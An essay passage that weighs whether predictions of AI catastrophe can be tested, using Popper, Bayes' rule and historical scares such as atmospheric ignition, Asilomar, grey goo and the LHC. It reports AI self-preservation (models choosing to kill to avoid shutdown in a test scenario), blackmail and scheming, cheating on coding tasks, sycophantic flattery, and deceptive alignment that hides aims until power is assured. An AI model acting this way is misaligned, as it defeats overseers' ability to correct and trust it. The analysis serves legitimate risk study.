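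| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity some day | A catastrophe | No observation |
| AI will never destroy humanity | No observation | A catastrophe |
| AI will destroy humanity before 2040 | A catastrophe before 2040 | Humanity's survival until 2040 |

A well-tested law can rule out a possibility, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines, but nobody has such a law about AI.

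People who predict catastrophe bear part of the burden of proof. Their prediction gains no support from being unrefuted, because nobody could have refuted it. People who predict safety have made the more testable claim, and it has passed every test so far. But nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that refuted it, so the record will show no failures whenever anyone consults it, however large the danger was. Both sides therefore need other kinds of evidence.

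Popper pointed out that a claim that something exists can become testable as part of a larger theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Those properties gave them something to check, which the bare claim that the element existed had not. To be testable in the same way, a prediction of AI catastrophe must be part of a theory that explains how the catastrophe would come about and also has consequences for existing AI systems.

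### The charge that the prediction is unfalsifiable

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, described AI as a computer program that people own and control "like any other technology", which is close to Asimov's starting point. Andreessen then asked what testable hypothesis predicts catastrophe, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know "when we are getting into a danger zone". He complained that the answer is mostly just "You can't prove it won't happen!" If that were the only answer, he would be right to reject it, because the same could be said of any imagined disaster. He also found the position so unscientific that he questioned its supporters' motives, but their motives don't affect whether anyone can test their claims.

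Academics have made a milder form of the complaint. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that people can judge how plausible the futures in these papers are but cannot prove or disprove them. They recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the features AI would need for that outcome to happen.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the fullest case that these predictions can't be tested. Its three writers founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, and they say that critics accuse their work of leading to the end of the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone,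 and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (Astral Codex Ten, *Book Review*). Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work, with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in segyges, *Counting Arguments and AI*).

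The claim that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone is, in principle, easier to refute than the milder claim that AI could destroy humanity. A single such superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, provided the claim included a deadline. But nobody can safely run that test, a problem Asimov also saw with nuclear winter. Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead that the theory behind the claim make predictions about weaker systems, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

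The theory starts from how developers train these systems. They use gradient descent, a procedure that changes the numbers in a network a little at a time so that the network scores better on its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring and produced people who like ice cream. They think nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power, just as nobody could easily have predicted the taste for ice cream. They expect the AI to want something very different from what people want and to kill everyone as a side effect of getting it.

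Barnett and colleagues complain that the chapter making this argument has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research. They also reject its comparison between natural selection and gradient descent, because natural selection can only work through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They conclude that developers do get what they train for. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was also posted, replied that developers can reach every connection but don't control them one by one. The commenter argued that developers write a simple scoring rule and a simple updating rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. The two sides disagree about how closely behaviour follows training, which people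 can study in existing systems.

### Alien drives, human drives and cookies

An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of incident as evidence that AI systems already have alien drives:

- Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed and wrote malicious programs.
- Models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in an imaginary scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
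- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think their theory predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that every example is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They argue that the examples better fit a theory of human drives, and that the behaviour is rare anyway.

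S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who answered the essay point by point, gives stranger examples. GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. Two Claude models share the interest in spirals. According to S.K., Grok played Hitler after being given a badly written instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Hardly any person would respond to that instruction in the same way.

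Spirals are better evidence of alien drives than blackmail is, but they also show how vague the prediction was. The theory predicts strange behaviour without specifying any, so triangles would have supported it equally well. Its defenders could make it much easier to test by writing down beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human.

The distinction may not matter for safety. Another commenter on the forum called it a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. S.K. similarly argues that if AI systems have human drives, making them safe may be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. This may well be a better argument for worry than the book's, but it is a different one. The critics' complaint is justified if people keep the conclusion and change the theory whenever the evidence goes against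 it.

The critics' main evidence comes from everyday use. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say the theory would "most naturally predict" such plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares give this evidence little weight because developers have repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, so friendly words reveal little about the aims behind them.

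The essay's reply is an analogy to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, from generosity to a plan to poison everybody, but nobody should take the poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot. Likewise, Barnett and colleagues accept that every chatbot could logically be hiding murderous aims, but they see no specific reason to believe it.

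The essay also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were making their case long before today's chatbots existed, foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave well. According to the essay, when the evidence arrived, they said it had been compatible with their theory all along. Popper's requirement for a severe test applies here. The theory must be definite enough that nobody can add a new assumption without others noticing.

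The essay's two main complaints are that the theory is unfalsifiable and that friendly chatbots count against it. These are compatible only if they concern different versions of the theory, since no evidence can count against an unfalsifiable one. Friendly chatbots are evidence against a version that expects weak systems to plot openly. They don't refute a version that assumes weak systems have no reason to plot or have learned to hide it, but that version predicts much less about chatbots.

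A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but people should be less sure of it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the demand for predictions about earlier systems. It treats disagreement among the arguments as a reason to be wary of high probabilities, but not as much of a reason to think the risk is smaller. That is a sensible response to the book, whose thesis leaves no room for doubt. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees with about half of the book but finds that it proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

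Confident predictions of safety have the same weakness, because they are also forecasts about systems nobody has built. Barnett and colleagues, for example, reject the book's claim that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe, and expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems as systems grow more powerful.

### A worked example with friendly chatbots

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. It is simplest with odds:

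odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation if the theory is true ÷ its probability if the theory is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the theory that current training leaves AI systems with aims that would be disastrous in a superintelligence. She then observes that chatbots are mostly friendly, which she thinks had a 90% chance of happening if the theory is false. Her new probability for the theory depends on how likely she thinks friendly chatbots would be if it is true.

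| What the theory implies | Chance of friendly chatbots if it is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aims usually show in weak systems | 30% | 1/3 | 7.7% |
| Bad aims sometimes show in weak systems | 60% | 2/3 | 14.3% |
| Training makes weak systems act friendly whatever their aims | 90% | 1 | 20% |

Barnett and colleagues interpret the theory roughly as described in the top row. Yudkowsky and Soares's interpretation is close to the one in the bottom row, since they call an AI's friendly talk "just not very much evidence" about what goes on inside it.

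In the bottom row, friendly chatbots are not evidence against the theory, but hostile ones would not have been evidence for it either, because their chance would have been 10% whether it was true or false. A theory gains no support from observations that its rival predicts equally well. A theory that allows for everything by dividing its probability among all the outcomes does worse. Suppose friendly, hostile and erratic chatbots each have a one-third chance under such a theory, while friendly ones have a 90% chance under its rival. When friendly chatbots arrive, the first theory becomes less likely to be true.

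In the middle row, by contrast, hostile chatbots would have had a 40% chance if the theory were true and 10% if it were false, so seeing them would have raised her belief from 20% to 50%. Seeing friendly chatbots must therefore lower it, in this case to 14.3%. Yudkowsky and Soares can't count hostile behaviour as evidence for their theory without counting friendly behaviour as evidence against it, but they can consistently treat the friendly behaviour as weak evidence. If friendliness is very likely whether or not the theory is true, seeing it changes belief little, while a rare exception may change it a lot.

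How strongly the six incidents support the theory that AI systems have alien aims also depends on how likely the incidents would be without such aims. If systems that learn from human writing would sometimes blackmail and flatter people anyway, the incidents are nearly as likely either way. They would then be only weak evidence for the theory, but they would not be evidence that the systems are safe.

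In the cookie example the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because kind colleagues and poisoners both bring cookies. The poison theory is absurd because its starting probability is very low, since people often bring cookies to the office and very rarely murder their coworkers. Nobody has a record like that for superintelligence, so anyone who uses the analogy is assuming a low starting probability, which is much of what the two sides dispute. A closer analogy would be a coworker whom someone had coached for months to seem kind. His cookies would be weaker evidence of kindness, though the coaching might also have made him kind.

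Millions of friendly conversations with the same model also provide little more evidence than the first few, because the same training shaped them all. If that training taught the model to hide its aims, it will probably hide them in every conversation. If instead each conversation were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.99, a thousand of them would divide the odds by about 23,000.

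### Predictions on record in advance

Some people predicted in writing what AI systems would do, so it is too broad to say that the whole case for AI risk only explains things afterwards. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions.

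Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would resist being shut down concerns systems that can reason about themselves and the world. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years and none has resisted being switched off, but this counts against his chess example only if it is read literally, because these programs have no representation of an off switch. The prediction applies better to agents that understand that a shutdown would stop them from finishing a task. If such agents always let people shut them down, without any training or instruction to do so, that would count against the prediction. Resistance even in a minority of cases would support it, unless the agents were only imitating stories about robots. The phrase "sufficiently advanced" weakens the prediction, because a defender can always say that an obedient agent wasn't advanced enough.

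In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described what they called deceptive alignment. A system may have an aim of its own, know that it is in training, and expect training to change that aim if it misbehaves. Such a system has a reason to behave well until training ends. Experimenters can try to create these conditions by giving a model an aim, telling it that training will change the aim, and letting it know which conversations count as training. If capable models repeatedly behaved the same whether or not a conversation counted as training, that would be evidence against the prediction.

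In an exchange that began in November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected slower change, gave 8%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, Bayes' rule doubles the odds of his view against Christiano's. The odds would have fallen by about a tenth if no system had succeeded. The result is evidence about how fast AI improves, but it provides hardly any evidence about what goals AI will have.

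The same limit applies to a more dramatic case from November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared it to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

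This partly answers Andreessen's question about the danger zone. But when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material in order to find a proof. The proof has now been found without anything like that happening. It shows that AI has become very capable at mathematics, but Understanding AI points out that this skill may not carry over to tasks as ordinary as planning a wedding. No one can measure how far an AI that can prove theorems is from being able to overpower humanity, whereas physicists can say how far a given stock of uranium is from a bomb.

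A correct prediction also does little to support a theory if everyone in the field already expected the result. On Popper's account, testing a theory requires predictions that existing theory does not yield. Some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with foreseeing reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay, a commenter objected that researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 simulation, a program learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving toward its goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In 2004, a Lego robot meant to follow a track learned to drive forward along one stretch and then reverse over it. Anyone who knew these cases could have predicted, without a theory of alien drives, that later systems would also hack their rewards.

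Yudkowsky generally answers demands for more predictions by saying that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps along the way. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. However, physicists know this because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next week. People who know how a process will end usually know something about its middle or have seen it happen before, and nobody has seen it happen with superintelligence.

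### Systems beyond a threshold of capability

More facts about present-day AI may not bring the two sides much closer. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the state of the technology but disagreed about how quickly capability would grow and whether people could recover from failures. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize disagree in much the same way.

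The book's central claim is about AI capable of defeating humanity. S.K. explains why the behaviour of less capable AI might look reassuring. No current model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying. On this view, both theories predict no attempts, so the absence of attempts is little evidence for either (in Bayes' terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

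Yet some of the theory's claims concern systems that already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers may train a system to do something other than what they meant, that the system may develop motives the training did not aim at, and that it may act on those motives in new ways once it has more power. ChatGPT's excessive flattery is an example of the first claim. S.K. blames a reward that favoured flattery although OpenAI's published rules forbid it. Barnett and colleagues could accept this example and still say that developers get what they train for, since the reward produced the behaviour it favoured. It is harder to establish whether a system has motives of its own. Researchers can look for aims that persist across very different situations, but they cannot observe what the system would do with power it lacks.

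Researchers can lead a weak system to believe that it could get away with misbehaving, which tests what it is inclined to do separately from what it is able to do. The results need careful interpretation, because a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason, and one that misbehaves may be acting out a story it has read. Repeating such tests on successive models helps. If misbehaviour became rarer as models grew more capable, even when they believed they would succeed, that would count against predictions of catastrophe. If it became more common, or if models behaved worse the surer they were that nobody was watching, that would count in favour of those predictions.

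How much people can learn from these tests also depends on how quickly AI crosses the threshold. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that period, systems with bad aims could succeed at smaller things, such as stealing money or hiding from their developers. If the theory is right, some of them should try, and people should catch some of those. A sudden jump in capability would leave no such period. To keep the theory testable, its defenders would have to say in advance roughly where the threshold lies. Otherwise, they could explain away any system that behaves well by saying it was below the threshold.

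The hardest case to test is a system that behaves well until it is sure of winning. Until then, it would behave exactly like a safe system, so observing its behaviour could not distinguish the two. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by reading a system's aims directly from its network, but according to S.K.'s summary of the book, today's methods are far from good enough to explain why an AI does one thing rather than another.

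## How earlier fears about inventions turned out

Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so many people who doubt the danger argue from history. They say that people have always feared new inventions and that these fears have usually been wrong, so fears about AI will probably be wrong too.

People who compare fears about AI to fears about earlier inventions take many of their examples from the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper cuttings that show people worrying about novels, bicycles, telephones, radio and the like. Andreessen recommended it in his 2023 essay as evidence that every important technology sets off a panic. According to algon33, a pseudonymous blogger, LeCun has compared the fear of AI doom to fears about coffee. Coffee did cause a panic in England. In December 1675 Charles II ordered the coffee houses to close because he thought his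 subjects were spreading sedition in them, but he withdrew the order within two weeks.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the argument in a 2013 law-review article on "technopanics", by which he meant intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He thinks people usually adapt and the panic fades, so lawmakers should seldom restrict a technology in advance. He allows exceptions for harms that would be irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether AI could cause such a harm.

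Others make stronger claims. City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* says the fear that a major advance will cause mass unemployment or other widespread hardship "has never once proved correct". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) lists fears for civilisation itself, from nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. It notes that civilisation has survived, and treats the fear of AI as the latest in the series.

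Fearing that an invention will cause hardship is very different from fearing that it will end civilisation, and the second fear is much more recent. A writer in Palladium found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light arrived, and concluded that it spread only after the First World War. Asimov dated it to the atomic bomb in 1945. On either account, the long history of worry about looms and coffee includes almost no predictions of extinction.

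### How to choose the cases

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that the coffee comparison was like arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. One mistaken fear shows only that fears can be mistaken, which everybody already knew. A past fear picked at random that proved groundless would be slight evidence about fears in general, but one picked because it was groundless is no evidence, since anyone looking for such a fear was bound to find one.

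Alexander noticed the same fault in an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts have been wrong to call something impossible, but they have often been right, as they were about perpetual motion. Neither kind of story can serve as a rule of thumb unless somebody shows which mistake is more common, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

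A fair count would need cases from all four cells of this table.

| | People raised an early alarm | Few people raised an early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm followed** | Leaded petrol, New York's overhead wires, nuclear weapons | Ozone-destroying refrigerants |
| **Little harm followed** | Bicycles, telephones | Paper clips and most other inventions |

A collection of foolish fears includes only cases where people raised an alarm and no harm followed. To find out how often alarms are mistaken, a historian would also need the cases where harm did follow. To find out whether an alarm is a useful warning sign, she would also need cases where nobody raised one, so that she could compare how often harm occurred with and without an alarm.

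Some well-known inventions did prove harmful. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead compound that oil companies had started adding to petrol. The physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Warnings about tobacco took even longer to confirm. James I of England called smoking dangerous to the lungs in 1604, but researchers did not publish strong statistical evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer until 1950, when hundreds of millions of people were smoking. Tobacco still kills roughly seven million people a year.

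Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were not feared at first. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut production.

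New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear the electric wires over their streets. In October 1889 a lineman called John Feeks touched a live overhead wire in Manhattan and died in front of a crowd. The city had dangerous lines cut down, and companies moved others underground. The physicists who feared the atomic bomb were also right, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 150,000 people. The larger fear was of a nuclear war that ends civilisation. No such war has happened, but the weapons still exist, so it is too early to call that fear mistaken.

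People prevented some of these harms because others had warned them. A Palladium article rightly lists ozone loss among the problems that industrial society solved, but that happened after scientists raised an alarm and governments acted. Programmers likewise spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, yet many people later remembered the "Y2K bug" as a panic about nothing. If we count every feared disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm, we will wrongly include warnings that worked.

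Even the fears that people now cite as silly may not have been false alarms. In "The Doomers Were Right", an essay from October 2025, algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee houses did become meeting places for revolutionaries. algon33 also blames television and the internet for destroying people's ability to read complex works, but offers no data for this. The essay concedes that the people who raised these fears exaggerated, and that most of the changes were worth having.

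These examples came from the other side, so algon33 did not select them for being true. They show that whether a fear was wrong depends on which part of it one judges. The City AM column counts the Luddites, the textile workers who attacked machines in the 1810s, among those who were wrong, because Britain went on to grow rich. That refutes the fear that machines would ruin Britain, but not a stocking knitter's fear for his own trade.

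People who fear an invention often misjudge how much harm it will do. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly by air power. Bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but a writer in Palladium estimates that the war killed about seven per cent of Europe's population, mostly with bullets and artillery. Baldwin was partly right about the mechanism but greatly overestimated the damage. Someone who names a plausible mechanism for a disaster therefore still has to show how much damage it would do.

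### Fire in the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the worry was about nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere. At a high enough temperature, two nitrogen nuclei can overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse, typically into magnesium and helium, releasing energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction would spread around the planet.

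J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, took a train to discuss the danger that it might ignite the atmosphere with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, later the laboratory's head of theory, did the calculations. In an interview printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he remembered finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and Edward Teller soon agreeing. But no one had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Just before the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Leslie Groves was annoyed but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

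Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. A fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere lets them through. The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of production to get a safety factor, and the fire goes out if this factor is above 1.

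Where they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react as readily at low energies as at high ones. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. They estimated that heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The bomb in the 1945 test contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and Wiescher and Langanke estimate that nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees.

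The popular version of this story includes a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), a physicist, found no basis for any such number in the 1946 report when he examined it for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Bethe told him through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Bethe held that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Compton's words in Buck's interview repeat his memoir almost exactly, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

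Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less absolute, leaving open a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted better measurements. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built an accelerator that could make those measurements, and they found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not catch fire.

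The fear that a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction returned in a 1975 magazine article. The director of another weapons laboratory replied in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), which described a new calculation with a 375-megaton explosion and reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. A model ocean with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen in seawater that fuses most easily, did not sustain a reaction either. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

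This fear was specific enough to check in advance because it depended on comparing two rates that physicists knew how to calculate. But they exploded the bomb in 1945 and did not measure the reaction until years later. A researcher quoted in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News) said that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their models were, although the models "were pretty good" in hindsight.

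### Genes in new hosts

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped from the laboratory, settled in people and spread the tumour virus's genes.

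In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. People feared an epidemic, possibly a very large one, but few expected it to end humanity.

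About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the moratorium with stronger containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. Containment measures included sealed cabinets, laboratories with low air pressure, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it paid for.

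No theory allowed anyone to calculate this danger the way physicists had calculated the other, so it took experiments to settle the matter. Researchers gave mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, and reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. Others found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. The rules loosened from the late 1970s, and since 1982 people with diabetes have injected human insulin made by altered bacteria. In half a century nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of experiment that worried Berg's group.

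Some people now cite Asilomar as an overreaction and others as a model of responsible science. The absence of visible harm in the first few years is not enough to tell which view is right, because precautions were in force. The later record is better evidence, because scientists did the same experiments with much less protection and still caused no visible harm. However, it covers only those experiments and does not rule out that someone could engineer a dangerous virus on purpose.

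### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", hypothetical machines the size of molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if copying took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become about 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Within two days the assemblers would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material first. Drexler feared that tough assemblers able to feed on living things could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". It is the extreme case of the uncertainty about nanotechnology for which Hansson devised his tests. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy made self-replication the centre of a wider warning.

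The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out what the machines would need at each doubling. Robert Freitas, who studied the design of such machines, calculated in 2000 that their waste heat would reveal them or slow them down. If they heated the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, which would give people time to notice. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that assemblers could not work at all, because their arms would themselves be made of atoms and would be too thick and too sticky to handle other atoms.

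Drexler did not accept Smalley's objection, but he changed his mind about the accident. In "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that people could get everything they wanted from molecular manufacturing without free-roaming machines. A small factory with its tools fixed in place could make another factory, but it would depend on people for power, materials and instructions. A machine that also moved about, found its own fuel and materials, and copied itself in the open would be much harder to build and no more useful, so nobody would make one by mistake. Someone might still make one deliberately, but Phoenix and Drexler thought cheap new weapons were a more urgent danger.

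Nobody has built an assembler of either kind, so this fear has never been tested, and it would be wrong to count it as a predicted disaster that didn't happen. Engineers reconsidered the design and found that an assembler did not need to combine all the dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to worry less about an accident, but it is not evidence from experience that assemblers are safe.

### Black holes near Geneva

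When the Large Hadron Collider was about to start in 2008, some critics feared that it would make a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. According to a few speculative theories, the machine could make tiny black holes. Physicists expected them to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which no one had ever observed.

The usual reply, that such collisions happen in nature all the time, is incomplete. A cosmic ray, a fast particle from space, hits a particle nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth. The collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of what it makes could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

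In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any small black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarizes their three arguments, each designed to hold if the one before it failed. First, several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays long ago without being harmed. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, some theories imply they would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. Under theories in which they grew fast, cosmic rays would also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and those stars would have died much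 younger than the ones astronomers see.

Old stars provided evidence about the collider's danger before anyone switched it on. The collider has since run for years without harm, but that adds little evidence, because the stars had already been exposed to vastly more collisions.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that n inventions were independent and alike, and that each had the same probability p of causing human extinction. The chance that none of them did so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians define the 95% upper bound on p as the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

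(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If p were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty.

| Inventions with no extinction (n) | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A record of a hundred harmless inventions is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 3% from each, which is far more than anyone would accept from a new machine. The 3% is only an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. Kent stresses the difference between a bound and an estimate in his discussion of an earlier collider in New York State. One group of physicists had used astronomical observations to show that the chance that it would destroy the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and added that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a bound of 2 in a billion per year adds up to about 1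 over 500 million years, so it didn't rule out near-certain destruction in that time. Even over ten years, multiplying the bound by a world population of six billion gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent compared the risk with the rules for radiation hazards and argued for a limit of about 1 in a million billion per year, or lower.

The formula also assumes that the inventions are alike. Nobody has described a credible way for the telephone or the bicycle to end humanity, so their harmlessness is no evidence about inventions for which somebody has described one. Nobody built the assemblers, one of the four cases above, and the other three alone would leave a bound of 63%. For colliders, the physics is much better evidence than a count of survivals, so that figure is no reason for alarm. But the count is nearly worthless for a new invention that people have not been able to check in some other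 way.

The evidence is weaker still because no one would survive an extinction to record it. If 1,000 planets like Earth each developed 100 risky inventions, and each invention had a 3% chance of wiping out the inhabitants, about 48 planets would still be inhabited at the end. If the chance were 0.1%, about 905 would be. Historians on every surviving planet would look back on 100 inventions and no extinction, whichever rate was true. If we consider only what surviving historians would find in their records, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the records don't favor either rate.

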